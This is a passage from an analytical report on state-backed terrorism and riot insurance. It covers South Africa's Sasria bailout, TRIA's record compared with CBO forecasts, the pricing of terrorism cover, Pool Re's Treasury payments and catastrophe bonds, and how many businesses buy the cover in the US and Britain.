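Sasria is the clearest case of a state-backed insurer that ran out of money. On 7 July 2021, former president Jacob Zuma began a prison sentence for contempt of court. Protests in his home province, KwaZulu-Natal, turned into riots that spread to Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg. Over about nine days, more than 350 people died, and crowds looted or burned shopping centres, warehouses and factories.

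South African insurers exclude riot damage from ordinary policies and sell Sasria's cover alongside them, so almost all the insured losses from the nine days of rioting in 2021 fell on Sasria. Claims came to about 32 billion rand (roughly $2.2 billion, or £1.6 billion at 2021 exchange rates), more than ten times Sasria's annual premiums at the time. That is about as much as Pool Re has paid since 1993, even after adjusting Pool Re's payments for inflation.

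Sasria had reserves and some private reinsurance, but nowhere near enough. The South African Treasury rescued it in three steps:

- 3.9 billion rand soon after the riots
- 11 billion rand later in the same financial year
- 7.1 billion rand in the following year

The rescue totalled 22 billion rand, equal to about 69 percent of the claims. Some of the money rebuilt the capital that regulators require, so taxpayers paid less than 69 percent of the claims. But Sasria could not have paid in full without the rescue.

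The government did this although Sasria has no formal guarantee. Ministers had little choice, because the state owned the company and letting it fail would have left thousands of shops and factories unpaid in two provinces that had just had riots. The money was a contribution from the owner, whereas Pool Re would have to repay whatever it drew from the British Treasury.

Sasria covers more than terrorism. Its policies include strikes, riots, civil commotion and public disorder, and claimants don't have to show that looters meant to coerce a government. Most of the looters would have failed TRIA's test. Riots can also spread from place to place, which a bomb can't. Mpumi Tyikwe, Sasria's chief executive, writes in his introduction to WTW's survey that social media can quickly turn a local incident into a much wider one. In July 2021, claims came from hundreds of places in the same week, so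 insuring property in many locations, which normally protects an insurer, was little help.

### Sri Lanka: a small fund and a lost tourist season

On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers attacked three churches and three luxury hotels in Sri Lanka and killed more than 260 people. Insurers there pass their cover for strikes, riots, civil commotion and terrorism to the National Insurance Trust Fund, a state body that grew out of arrangements made during the country's civil war. The hotels' damage claims therefore went to a public fund.

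A dependable total for those claims is hard to establish. The damage was limited to parts of a few buildings, and the evidence from Mumbai suggests that a pool with reasonable reserves could have covered it. Nothing comparable to Sasria's recapitalisation is on record for Sri Lanka, so it should not be classed with South Africa as an insurance rescue.

The state did spend money outside the fund. It paid families 1 million rupees for each person killed and arranged for tourism businesses to suspend loan repayments. Tourists stayed away from the whole island for months, and undamaged hotels lost most of their guests. As at Borough Market, this income was lost without physical damage, so the insurance fund had never covered the attack's largest economic loss.

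### Israel: compensation without insurance

Israel's arrangement differs most from the British and American models. The Israel Tax Authority runs the Property Tax Compensation Fund, which pays owners for damage from war and hostile acts. Owners are legally entitled to this money without buying insurance, although households can buy extra protection for their contents. Taxes on property transactions finance the fund.

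The fund has paid for damage from Hamas's attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, and from the wars that followed. It has also compensated businesses for lost income, on special terms that the government drew up because reservists were away and whole towns had been evacuated. In June 2025, Iranian missiles led to tens of thousands of new claims in less than two weeks. The fund has paid well over 10 billion shekels, or about $3 billion, since October 2023, and the final amount will be higher.

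All of this is public money, but the fund pays first, with no private company holding a retention beneath it, so the payments should not be treated as a state rescue of insurers. The fund also covers war damage, which other schemes exclude. Pool Re's war exclusion, for example, means it would not cover damage from a missile that another state fired at London. The Israeli figures therefore mix damage from terrorism in the British sense with damage from rockets, missiles and military operations.

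### The ledger

The table shows what each scheme has paid and the public money it used. It excludes aid that governments gave directly to victims. The periods differ because the evidence covers different years for different schemes.

| Scheme | Period | Paid by the scheme | State money used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, TRIA | 2002 to September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing for claims |
| Britain, Pool Re | 1993 to March 2026 | £634 million | Nothing |
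| France, GAREAT | Attacks up to June 2017 | Nothing after three major attacks | None known |
| Germany, Extremus | 2002 to 2026 | No large claim known | None known |
| Netherlands, NHT | 2003 to 2026 | No large claim known | None known |
| Australia, ARPC (terrorism only) | 2003 to November 2025 | Nothing; insurers bore about A$2 million | Nothing |
| Spain, Consorcio | Madrid 2004 and Barajas 2006 | Tens of millions of euros each | Nothing beyond its own reserves |
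| India, terrorism pool | Mumbai 2008 | Several billion rupees | Nothing |
| South Africa, Sasria | Riots of July 2021 | About 32 billion rand | 22 billion rand |
| Sri Lanka, National Insurance Trust Fund | Easter 2019 | Hotel claims, total uncertain | No rescue known; the fund is itself a state body |
| Israel, compensation fund | Since October 2023 | Well over 10 billion shekels | All of it |

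The figures rest on evidence of different quality:

- **United States.** The zero follows from the absence of any certificate.
- **Britain.** Pool Re publishes the total in its annual accounts. It is in the money of each year and leaves out what members paid under their retentions. The amounts for the years 1993 to 1996 apply Pool Re's rounded 95 percent to its total, so they could be a few million pounds out.
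- **France.** The statement comes from Pool Re rather than from GAREAT's own accounts, and it stops in mid-2017.
- **Germany and the Netherlands.** These entries rest on the absence of any reported large claim, which is weaker evidence than an audited zero. Either scheme may have paid small claims.
- **Australia.** The figure is the approximate sum of claims after the only declaration in the period, all of which stayed within insurers' retentions.
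- **Spain and India.** These are orders of magnitude for single attacks. The Spanish entry omits decades of smaller ETA claims.
- **South Africa.** The claims figure is rounded, and the state's contribution is the sum of the three transfers.
- **Sri Lanka.** The fund's liability is clear from its role, but the amount is not.
- **Israel.** The figure is a minimum and covers war damage and lost income as well as terrorism.

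## Comparing expected with actual losses

CBO's forecasts of federal payments for terrorist attacks between 2005 and 2020 add up to about $13 billion, including $1.5 billion for the 2005 extension, which PropertyCasualty360 (2006) described as the expected value of payments from the government. The Treasury has paid nothing. The forecasts may have been far too high, but a run of years without a payment is weak evidence of that, because the risk lies mostly in rare, very large losses.

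### Matching each forecast with its record

CBO's figures are averages weighted by probability. They cover several different quantities, and each needs its own comparison.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a covered attack in a year (2004) | About 50 percent | No certified attack |
| Insured losses that TRIA would cover (2015) | About $2.1 billion a year, rising with the economy | No certified losses |
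| Federal payments under the 2015 law | $3.1 billion over ten years | Nothing |
| Effect of the 2015 law on the budget | Gain of about $0.4 billion over ten years | Nothing, apart from running costs |

The forecast of insured losses is best compared with all terrorism claims, certified or not, because deductibles can keep federal payments at zero even after a costly attack. The known claims from Boston and San Bernardino come to millions of dollars, so adding them would hardly narrow the gap between expected and actual losses.

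The budget forecast, by contrast, was about $0.4 billion too favorable to the government. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected $3.1 billion of extra spending and about $3.5 billion of extra revenue, but without an attack there was neither. The projected gain came partly from the 140 percent surcharge rate. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) also estimated that the program would save the government money on average.

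### What 23 clean years can rule out

Certified losses did not pass the trigger in any of the program's 23 full years, from 2003 to 2025. If the probability of passing it is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of 23 years with no losses above the trigger is (1 − p)^23.

| Yearly chance of a payment | Chance of 23 clean years |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 79 percent |
| 2 percent | 63 percent |
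| 5 percent | 31 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 12.2 percent | 5 percent |

The last row gives the usual 95 percent upper bound. If the yearly chance were above about 12 percent, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The record does little to distinguish between chances below that level. Someone who thought 2 percent and 5 percent equally likely in 2003 should now, after 23 years, favor 2 percent by only about two to one.

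CBO's 2004 figure of about 50 percent a year is much harder to reconcile with the record. At that rate, the chance of 23 years without a covered attack is about 1 in 8 million, and even five such years would have only a 3 percent chance. Either attacks were much rarer than CBO thought, or the Treasury Secretary was much less likely to certify them. If the Secretary certified one in five of the attacks CBO had in mind, the yearly chance of a covered attack would be 10 percent, and 23 years without one would have a 9 percent chance.

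The starting date also matters. Counting from 2003 leaves out September 11, the attack that led Congress to create the program. Counting from 2001 gives one catastrophic year in 25, or 4 percent a year. Neither count is neutral, because one starts just after the attack and the other starts in the year it happened.

### Why the years are not alike

The calculation treats each year as an independent draw from the same probability distribution, but the program's rules changed. Attacks without a foreign link did not qualify until the end of 2007, and the trigger rose from zero to $200 million.

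The frequency and severity of terrorism also change over time. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, counted 180 deadly attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, with much of the rise coming from Iraq and Afghanistan. Their forecasts assume a steady process, which they concede is unlikely in the long term. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the frequency of severe terrorist events*, found that the typical severity of attacks drifted up and down over about 13 years.

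A record without payments is less informative when risk stays low or high for many years. Suppose the whole period from 2003 to 2025 was equally likely to be calm, with a 1 percent chance of a payment each year, or dangerous, with a 9 percent chance. The average annual chance is still 5 percent, but the chance of 23 years without a payment is 45 percent, compared with 31 percent if the risk were 5 percent every year. A calm period can also end, so the 12 percent bound applies to the past period and may not hold in 2027.

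### Why an average is a poor test

The same average loss can come from very different attacks. In the next table, each row assumes that attacks of a single size produce the whole of CBO's $2.1 billion a year. (This is an illustration; CBO used a mixture of sizes.)

| Size of every attack | Yearly chance needed | Chance of 23 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 42 percent | About 1 in 280,000 |
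| $20 billion | 10.5 percent | 8 percent |
| $50 billion | 4.2 percent | 37 percent |
| $650 billion | 0.3 percent | 93 percent |

Twenty-three years without a federal payment are therefore strong evidence against frequent attacks causing a few billion dollars in losses, but almost no evidence about the likelihood of a nuclear attack. The record raises doubts about CBO's 2014 estimate of federal payments, which came almost entirely from attacks small enough for compulsory surcharges to cover. That estimate was too high if it came mostly from the smaller of these attacks, but the record is unsurprising if the estimate came mostly from the larger ones.

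One very large attack would reverse the comparison. By CBO's count, September 11 caused roughly $44 billion of insured losses in 2014 dollars, about 21 times the $2.1 billion annual average. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a GAO statement to Congress, describes a hypothetical $50 billion attack in 2012 that hit the ten largest commercial insurers equally. Under the terms of the time, the government would have been left with $23 billion to pay after compulsory surcharges, well above the $13 billion of gross payments that CBO had forecast for 16 years.

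Better data on attacks would not settle how likely another attack on the scale of September 11 is. Clauset and Woodard had records of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack of September 11, fitted a curve to the attacks that killed at least ten people, and calculated how likely the period was to include an attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They repeated this on 10,000 resampled versions of the data. The estimated probability was 30 percent with a power-law curve, 19 percent with a stretched exponential and 11 percent with a log-normal. All three are standard curves for quantities with occasional extremes, and statistical tests could not establish which was right. Forty years of worldwide data left estimates that differed nearly threefold, and the US program has no claims to work with.

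Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021 if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. By the usual counts none happened, which doesn't refute the forecast, since it gave that outcome a 54 to 81 percent chance. Deaths are a poor guide to insurance claims. Islamic State's killing of more than a thousand captured cadets at Camp Speicher, in Iraq, in June 2014 would have cost an insurer of buildings almost nothing.

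Pool Re's history shows that a short claims record can greatly overstate later losses. Claims from its first four years cost it about £603 million, or £150 million a year. Projecting that rate over the next 29 years would have given about £4.4 billion, but Pool Re paid at most £32 million. Statistics on the earlier bombs could not have predicted the IRA's lasting ceasefire in 1997 or the Good Friday Agreement in 1998.

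Sasria's history is misleading in the opposite direction. A comparison of its premiums and claims over the 42 years to June 2021 would have left out the nine days of riots that followed, which cost more than ten years of premiums. One such loss in the 47 years from 1979 to 2025 is also too little to estimate the risk precisely, since it is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any yearly chance from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 9.

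### Why the US program has paid nothing

Four explanations are possible: there was no large attack, attacks killed people without destroying much property, the Secretary withheld certification, or insurers' deductibles had grown too large. One way to distinguish them is to check, for each attack, whether the Treasury would have paid if the Secretary had certified it.

Certifying the 2013 Boston bombing as an act of terrorism would not have led to a payment, because property and casualty claims were roughly $2 million, about 2 percent of that year's $100 million trigger. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the Treasury reviewed the bombing internally without telling the public.

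Other deadly attacks left similarly small property claims because guns and vehicles do little damage to large buildings. A gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, and a driver killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Both men had declared allegiance to Islamic State, so a coercive purpose was at least arguable.

The Las Vegas shooting is the one known case in which certification might have led to a payment. Insurers' $751 million share of the settlement was far above the 2017 trigger of $140 million. Even with certification, if ten insurers had split the cost equally, each would have lost about $75 million, and only those with less than about $375 million of eligible premium would have exceeded their deductibles. The shooting was not certified because of the law's purpose test rather than official reluctance.

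Rising deductibles do not explain why the federal program has made no payments so far, because no certified loss has ever reached them. But an attack that would have led to federal payments in 2003 might lead to none today, so another decade without payments would be weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

The evidence therefore supports the narrow explanation that since 2002 no attack in the United States has combined a provable coercive purpose with a large insured loss. It is much harder to establish whether this was due to good policing, a weak enemy or luck. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square, in one of the most heavily insured districts in the country, but it failed to explode, so a claims record would show no loss from it. Clauset and Woodard note that their own data similarly contain only the attacks that security services did not prevent.

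### What would count against the forecasts

More quiet years will help test only the high estimates. If the record stays clean to the end of 2031, a 10 percent yearly chance can be rejected at the usual 5 percent significance level. Rejecting a 2 percent chance would take a record of 149 clean years, and rejecting 1 percent would take 299.

Bad years would be much more informative. If the true chance of a payout were 2 percent a year, two years with payouts would occur in about one in 260 five-year periods. A legislator who saw that should immediately abandon the low estimate or conclude that the threat had changed.

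Combining countries' records guarantees a low estimate if the countries are chosen because they had no large payments. The US, German, Dutch and Australian schemes have together run for about 92 years since 2003 without a known large payment, which would lower the upper bound on the annual chance of one to about 3 percent. But that list leaves out India, where a pool paid several billion rupees for the Mumbai attacks, and Israel. The threat in Sydney is also a poor guide to the threat in New York.

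A single attack would let analysts check the parts of a forecast that don't depend on how often attacks happen. They could compare insurers' answers to the Treasury's scenarios with the claims the insurers actually received, and see whether captives collected as large a share of the federal money as the Newark answers implied. They could also check the forecast of net savings, which assumes that the Treasury will collect the surcharges. Beider and Torregrosa warn that the government could lose money if an attack led to policy changes that stopped the surcharges from working as the law provides. If Congress waived them to help a weak economy recover, the savings forecast would be wrong even if CBO had predicted the damage exactly.

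## Judging price and take-up

A premium is the price of insuring against the losses that CBO tried to forecast, so the forecasts can help show whether terrorism cover has been cheap or expensive. The price also affects how many businesses buy cover, and therefore how much of the damage from an attack would be insured.

### What a fair price contains

In the invented city of the first section, the state pays $50 million in one year out of 100, so its share of the average annual loss is $500,000. A private reinsurer that took over this layer would need to collect that much each year to pay claims in the long run, plus perhaps $100,000 a year for staff and offices.

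The largest cost would be capital, because the reinsurer has to be able to pay $50 million at any time. If its investors put the whole sum into safe bonds and want an extra 3 percent a year for the risk of losing it, that adds $1.5 million. The total price is then $2.1 million, more than four times the average loss.

If the chance of the attack were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the average loss would double but the price would rise only about a quarter, to $2.6 million. For rare losses, the return that investors demand can affect the price more than the probability does. Real reinsurers need less capital than in this example because they cover many unrelated risks, which are unlikely to all cause losses in the same year.

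People who agree about the risk can still disagree about the fair price of a state guarantee. One view is that the price need only cover the average loss and some expenses, because a government can borrow after an attack instead of setting money aside beforehand. The opposing view is that taxpayers bear the risk as a reinsurer's investors would, and should earn a return for it.

### What American insurers charge

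The Federal Insurance Office estimates that American insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2025. That was between 1 and 2 percent of their premiums in the lines TRIA covers. Captives earned another $13.1 billion.

The $64.1 billion in premiums averages $2.8 billion a year. CBO's 2014 estimate put insured losses at $2.1 billion a year, of which the government would pay about $570 million, so insurers could expect to bear roughly $1.5 billion at most. By these figures, they charged nearly twice their expected losses, which is not an outlandish margin for a risk that needs a lot of capital. The comparison is rough, because it sets 23 years of premiums against a 2014 estimate. Insurers had no certified losses to pay and kept almost all the money, spending the rest on expenses and claims for smaller attacks.

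Most customers buy the cover as part of an ordinary policy. From 2023 to 2025, insurers that charged for it allocated an average of 2.3 to 2.8 percent of the policy's premium to terrorism, or $230 to $280 of a $10,000 premium. About 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, included it at no extra charge. GAO found that many insurers charge little or nothing for the cover, and that most control their exposure by limiting how much they sell in particular areas.

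Prices in some places are far from the averages. In workers' compensation, where insurers use terrorism models to set rates, the terrorism charge in 2025 ranged from 0.3 percent of premium in Vermont to 19 percent in the District of Columbia. Places of worship buy terrorism cover more often than businesses in other sectors, even though it makes up a larger share of their premiums.

Yearly totals also fluctuate. Terrorism premiums for domestic insurers other than captives fell from $3.3 billion in 2023 to $3.0 billion in 2024, then rose to $3.6 billion in 2025. General liability policies more than accounted for the 2025 rise, as their terrorism premiums went from $445 million to $1.14 billion. No obvious change in the threat explains such a large increase in one line of insurance, so changes in how insurers allocate or report premiums may be part of the reason.

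### Why terrorism-only policies cost twenty times as much

In 2025, certified standalone policies, which cover only terrorism and are backed by TRIA, cost $554 per $1 million of limit (the most the policy will pay). Terrorism cover inside ordinary policies cost $27 for the same limit.

If every claim used up the full limit and insurers had no other costs, $554 would cover one total loss about every 1,800 years, and $27 would cover one about every 37,000 years. Few people would think $27 reasonable for a Manhattan skyscraper, but most American commercial buildings are much less likely targets.

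Buyers with high-risk properties are the main reason for the gap. A business tends to look for a standalone policy if its property insurer leaves terrorism out, charges too much for it or covers it too narrowly. All three are more likely for a landmark or a tower in a big city, so the risks that ordinary insurers like least are concentrated in standalone policies.

The type of seller matters too, as the 2025 figures show.

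| Premium per $1 million of limit | Inside ordinary policies | Certified standalone policies |
|---|---|---|
| Larger US insurers | $20 | $484 |
| Foreign specialist insurers | $112 | $252 |
| Captives | $565 | $892 |
| All | $27 | $554 |

Captives sold only 280 of the 13,792 certified standalone policies but collected $441 million of the $621 million in premium, an average of nearly $1.6 million per policy. When a company buys from its own captive, the money stays within the group, so the $554 average depends heavily on charges that no outside buyer agreed to.

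Even with captives left out, a standalone policy among the larger US insurers costs 24 times as much per $1 million of cover as terrorism insurance inside an ordinary policy. The ordinary policies spread the terrorism charge over a vast number of shops, warehouses and offices in places unlikely to be attacked. They also include liability limits, which a terrorist attack would seldom trigger. Certified standalone policies make up about 13 percent of terrorism premium under the program but no more than about 1 percent of property limits.

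In 2025, standalone policies that TRIA does not back cost $54,731 on average, compared with $45,044 for certified ones, and they were more expensive in every category of insurer. This difference may not show how much the federal guarantee lowers prices, because the Treasury does not ask how much cover the non-certified policies provide. They could cost more simply because they provide more cover.

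### The dispute over free federal reinsurance

Insurers set these prices knowing that federal reinsurance would cost them nothing.

Several economists objected early on to free federal cover. Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued that a government that reinsures terrorism should charge for the risk. In 2004, Kent Smetters of the Wharton School went further, arguing that private markets could insure large terrorism losses and that the main obstacles were tax, accounting and regulatory rules that made it costly for insurers to hold spare capital. If he is right, free federal cover addresses a problem that other government policies helped to create.

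Douglas Holtz-Eakin (2005), then CBO's director, told the Senate banking committee that premiums closer to expected losses would help the country adapt faster to a lasting threat. Owners might strengthen existing buildings, and firms might spread their operations over more places. Congress could bring about such premiums by letting TRIA expire or by adding cost-based premiums to it. He expected that cutting the subsidy would cost the economy little. CBO included a premium among its policy options in 2007 and examined risk-based prices again in 2015.

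*CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its case for an upfront charge partly on CBO's estimate that premiums of nearly $600 million a year for six years would offset the government's projected losses. That annual sum is modest, about an eighth of the $4.7 billion that insurers, captives included, earned for terrorism cover in 2025.

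Defenders of the present arrangement answer that recoupment would return the government's money and, by Beider and Torregrosa's estimate, more than that on average. Recoupment also spares officials from pricing a risk that nobody can measure well. In return for the reinsurance, insurers must offer cover that many would otherwise restrict.

Even when recoupment covers the Treasury's losses, the insurer that received the federal payment may bear little of the cost. If an attack destroyed the $500 million tower in the earlier example, the Treasury would pay the property company's captive about $399 million and collect $559 million in surcharges. Because the surcharges would be spread over all eligible premium, the captive's own share would be about $8,500.

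If the chance of losing the tower is 1 in 1,000 each year, the federal cover is worth about $399,000 a year on average to the property company, which can expect to pay less than $10 a year for it. Other policyholders across the country pay the rest. The Treasury comes out ahead, as the defenders say. But the critics are also right that the owner of the riskiest building still has little financial reason to make it safer.

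CBO made the same criticism in general terms in 2015. It also conceded that businesses find it hard to judge the value of safety measures against terrorism, and that there was little evidence of how TRIA had changed their behavior. The critics' claims about who subsidizes whom are well supported, but nobody has measured how many security barriers or relocations the subsidy has prevented.

Setting a risk-based charge would be difficult. CBO suggested that the government could buy private reinsurance for part of its exposure and use the price as a guide, as Australia's scheme does. It also pointed to Britain, where the government must choose what percentage of premiums to charge.

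### What Pool Re pays for its guarantee

Pool Re has paid the British Treasury £2.37 billion, but most of the formula that sets these payments is recent. The Treasury's share of premiums rose from the original 10 percent to 50 percent shortly before CBO's 2015 analysis, and the Treasury now also receives 25 percent of each year's surplus.

Pool Re's accounts for the year to March 2026 show how the money moved:

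| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Premium from member insurers | 266.7 |
| Paid to the Treasury as half of premiums written | 131.9 |
| Paid to the Treasury as a quarter of the surplus | 101.2 |
| Paid to private reinsurers for retrocession | 52.2 |
| Investment result | 493.5 |

Pool Re paid the Treasury and the private reinsurers a total of £285.3 million, more than its members paid in. It could afford this only because its fund earned almost half a billion pounds. Investment income now pays for much of what the scheme does, and a new pool could not count on that income.

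Members also share in the surplus. In September 2025 they received a dividend of £86.4 million for the previous year's results, the same amount the Treasury had received as its quarter of that year's surplus. Dividends have totalled £597 million since 2016. They lower the real cost of the reinsurance for members, but insurers are not obliged to pass the money on to the businesses they insure.

The British government appears to charge far more for its guarantee than the guarantee costs it on average. A payment of £233.1 million a year would cover a £10 billion call on the Treasury once every 43 years. RMS, the modeling firm, estimates that losses to Pool Re will reach £700 million only about once in 37 years. Public money would not be needed until losses were some fifteen times larger, which must be much rarer.

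The difference is not pure profit for the state. The guarantee has no upper limit, so it covers nuclear attacks and other extreme events that no reinsurer would price. The payments are also partly a deposit, because the Treasury would have to return the £2.37 billion before lending Pool Re anything. The Treasury's only certain gain is the use of the money in years without a catastrophe.

Pool Re charges in advance, but it still cut its prices by 14 percent on average in October 2022, and by up to 30 percent outside the cities.

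### A market price from catastrophe bonds

Pool Re's catastrophe bonds give the closest indication of what private investors charge to bear terrorism risk. Pool Re has issued four, each running for about three years, and at least the two latest were for £100 million each. Investors receive interest on their money plus a spread that Pool Re pays for the protection.

The latest bond starts to pay when Pool Re's losses in a year pass £700 million, and it covers a share of losses up to £1 billion. Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2026-1)* (2026), an entry in a trade publication's deal directory, gives a 2.73 percent yearly chance that investors lose some of their money and an average yearly loss of 2.52 percent. *Pool Re lifts ILS protection to £200m with latest cat bond* (Wells, 2026) reports a spread of 5.5 percent. The multiple is the spread divided by the average loss, or 5.5 / 2.52 =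 2.18.

On the £100 million bond, investors receive £5.5 million a year and lose £2.52 million on average. The remaining £2.98 million is their reward for risking the whole sum. This is almost exactly the 3 percent assumed in the invented example, but the multiple is lower because the bond covers a more likely loss.

| Bond | Modeled average loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.71% | 5.9% | 2.18 |
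| 2022 | 2.38% | 5.5% | 2.31 |
| 2025 | 2.54% | 5.9% | 2.32 |
| 2026 | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.18 |

Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2025-1)* (2025) gives the figures for the first two bonds, and Pool Re (2025) confirmed the 5.9 percent on the third. For seven years investors have asked for a little over twice the modeled loss. Artemis noted that the latest multiple was lower than the previous one, but that some property catastrophe bonds had become cheaper much faster. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, was encouraged that the 2026 bond sold at a lower spread during a war in Iran.

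The multiple is only as reliable as the modeled loss in its denominator. Investors would collect 5.5 times their expected loss if the true average loss were 1 percent a year, but would barely break even if it were 5 percent.

Pool Re's history is a weak check on the model. No year from 1993 to 2025 cost it £700 million in the money of the time. If the model's estimate of a 2.73 percent annual chance of such a loss were right, 33 years without one would happen about 40 percent of the time. But a repeat of the Bishopsgate bomb would now cost Pool Re more than £1 billion and wipe out the bond. At today's costs, then, one year in 33 had such a loss, or 3 percent a year, and the two big bombs of 1996 might make a second. The model's figure looks reasonable if the future resembles the whole period, and high if the IRA's campaign was exceptional.

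A multiple of 2.2 would raise CBO's break-even premium for the United States from nearly $600 million to about $1.3 billion a year, more than a quarter of what insurers now earn from terrorism cover. A market price would probably be higher, since investors usually want higher multiples for rarer losses and the federal layer includes some very rare ones. A premium that covered only the average loss would still be well below any private competitor's price.

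### How many American businesses have cover

According to Treasury studies cited by the Federal Insurance Office, the US take-up rate for terrorism coverage rose from 27 percent in 2003, the first full year of TRIA, to about 60 percent by 2006. CBO found a similar rise among large businesses and property owners, from under 30 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent in 2013.

The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury in 2026 that property terrorism cover had become about 80 percent cheaper since the program began and that take-up had risen by roughly 130 percent. CBO attributed the fall in prices only partly to TRIA. It also cited a growing supply of insurance in general and changing views of the threat.

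Since 2016 the Treasury has collected figures directly from insurers, and measured take-up now depends on what one counts. The table leaves out captives and workers' compensation, where take-up is 100 percent by law.

| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 79% | 76% |
| Premium | 58% | 56% |
| Property limits | 51% | 41% |
| Liability limits | 59% | 77% |

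Take-up can differ depending on the measure used. In a hypothetical town, ten shops each pay $5,000 a year for $1 million of property cover, and eight of them have terrorism cover. One factory pays $100,000 a year for $90 million of property cover and has declined terrorism cover. Take-up is 73 percent by number of policies (8 of 11), 27 percent by premium ($40,000 of $150,000) and 8 percent by limits ($8 million of $100 million).

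The real gaps are smaller but in the same direction. Small and medium-sized American businesses often buy a package policy that combines several kinds of cover, and in 2025 about 90 percent of these policies included terrorism. Because there are so many of them, they raise take-up measured by number of policies. Large companies, which have specialist staff to decide whether the cover is worth buying, weigh more heavily in the other measures because their limits are bigger.

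The number of policies shows whether a typical shopkeeper is covered, but property limits are a better guide to the share of damage insurance would pay after a large bomb. Take-up is much lower when measured by limits. In 2025, 59 percent of the property cover that businesses had bought against other causes of damage did not extend to terrorism.

The fall from 51 to 41 percent in a single year is hard to interpret, however, because liability limits rose by 18 points and a few very large policies can shift either number. The Federal Insurance Office suggests that general changes in the insurance market, or other decisions by buyers that its data don't capture, may explain the decline.

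Regional figures for 2025 show a similar split. The Northeast had the lowest take-up by number of policies, at 70 percent, but the highest by property limits, at 52 percent. In the West, take-up was 79 percent by number of policies and 35 percent by property limits. A likely reason is that owners of large buildings in cities such as New York see a real risk or have lenders who insist on cover, while small firms in the West often get it without asking.

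There is little sign of adverse selection in terrorism insurance, where only businesses in danger buy cover and insurers have to keep raising prices. In 2025, take-up measured by property limits was 50 percent in 26 large metropolitan areas and 52 percent in the rest of the country, in a separate count that includes captives.

### How much price affects demand

Charging for federal reinsurance could undo much of this take-up if buyers were very sensitive to price, but the best-known study suggests that they are not. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (2015), by Erwann Michel-Kerjan, Paul Raschky and Howard Kunreuther, compared purchases of terrorism and ordinary property cover by more than 1,800 large American companies and found that demand for both responded only weakly to price.

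Suppose that a 10 percent rise in price cuts purchases of terrorism cover by 3 percent, an invented figure that economists would call a weak response. If insurers passed on the whole of a $600 million federal premium, prices would rise by about 13 percent and purchases would fall by about 4 percent. The program would then charge for its risk with only a small loss of cover.

A risk-based premium would fall mostly on a few city centers, where the increase could be several times the average. The study also covered only large companies buying in a market that already had a federal backstop, so its results can't be used to predict what would happen if prices returned to 2002 levels. They have little bearing on small firms that never decided whether to buy the cover because it came with their policy.

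### Compulsory, automatic and voluntary cover

Countries differ more in their rules about who gets cover than in their prices, and the differences in take-up are large.

| Where | Rule | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| France | Property policies must include terrorism | Nearly everyone with property insurance |
| US workers' compensation | Policies must include terrorism | 100 percent |
| Other US commercial lines | Insurers must offer it; customers may refuse | 76 percent of policies |
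| Germany, large risks | Businesses may buy a separate policy from Extremus | Low |
| Britain, small firms | Usually left out unless the customer buys it | About 5 percent |

French law has required property insurance to include terrorism cover since 1986. Because policyholders can't opt out, insurers don't have to worry that only those at high risk will buy it. But the owner of a warehouse in a small town helps pay to insure offices in Paris.

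Compulsory cover might drive insurers out of a market if it forced them to take risks they didn't want. In American workers' compensation, states require insurers to share the customers whom no insurer will accept voluntarily, so a large last-resort market would be a sign of strain. This market stayed between 4 and 6 percent of workers' compensation premiums from 2007 to 2024. That is reassuring about compulsory cover with a federal backstop, but it does not show that the market would cope without one.

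In Germany, by contrast, companies that want terrorism cover have to buy a separate policy. In its early years Extremus sold only about a thousand, and it collected much less in premiums than its founders had planned. Most German companies evidently thought the risk too small to justify a separate purchase, even though the federal guarantee behind Extremus made cover available.

Small firms in Britain are in a worse position than the German figures might suggest, because many don't know that they lack terrorism cover, which was once automatic. According to Pool Re's market consultation in early 2025, about 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have none. Pool Re wants to sell more reinsurance, but its members seem to agree that the gap is real.

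Price alone can't explain the low take-up among small British firms. Pool Re collected £266.7 million for reinsuring £2.3 trillion of property and business income in the year to March 2026, or about £116 for each £1 million. A firm's own premium would also include its insurer's retained risk and costs, but the sum is small next to the loss of a shop. The comparison with the United States is stronger evidence. About 90 percent of package policies there include terrorism, against 5 percent of small-firm policies in Britain. American insurers have to offer the cover and many add it free, whereas a British firm has to ask for it.

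To raise take-up, Pool Re has since April 2026 given member insurers a discount on their reinsurance if they include terrorism cover as standard in small firms' property policies, at little or no extra cost to the firms. Small firms then get the cover without having to ask for it. Pool Re's new yearly contracts, which cover an insurer's whole portfolio, made this simpler.

Angela Knight, who chairs Pool Re, expects thousands more businesses to gain cover, particularly in large cities. In the annual report, published in July 2026, Gray was still waiting for the first member to announce that it would make terrorism cover standard again. Insurers need about six to nine months after that decision to change their systems and issue policies, so the discount is very unlikely to affect take-up before 2027.

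## Judging whether public cover crowds out private cover

A private reinsurer has to charge for the capital it puts at risk, so it can't compete with a government that reinsures the same losses for free. Critics of TRIA conclude that free federal cover takes away private reinsurers' reason to enter the market, study terrorism and set capital aside for it. They add that it gives building owners less reason to reduce their risk, because neither owners nor insurers pay a price that fully reflects that risk.

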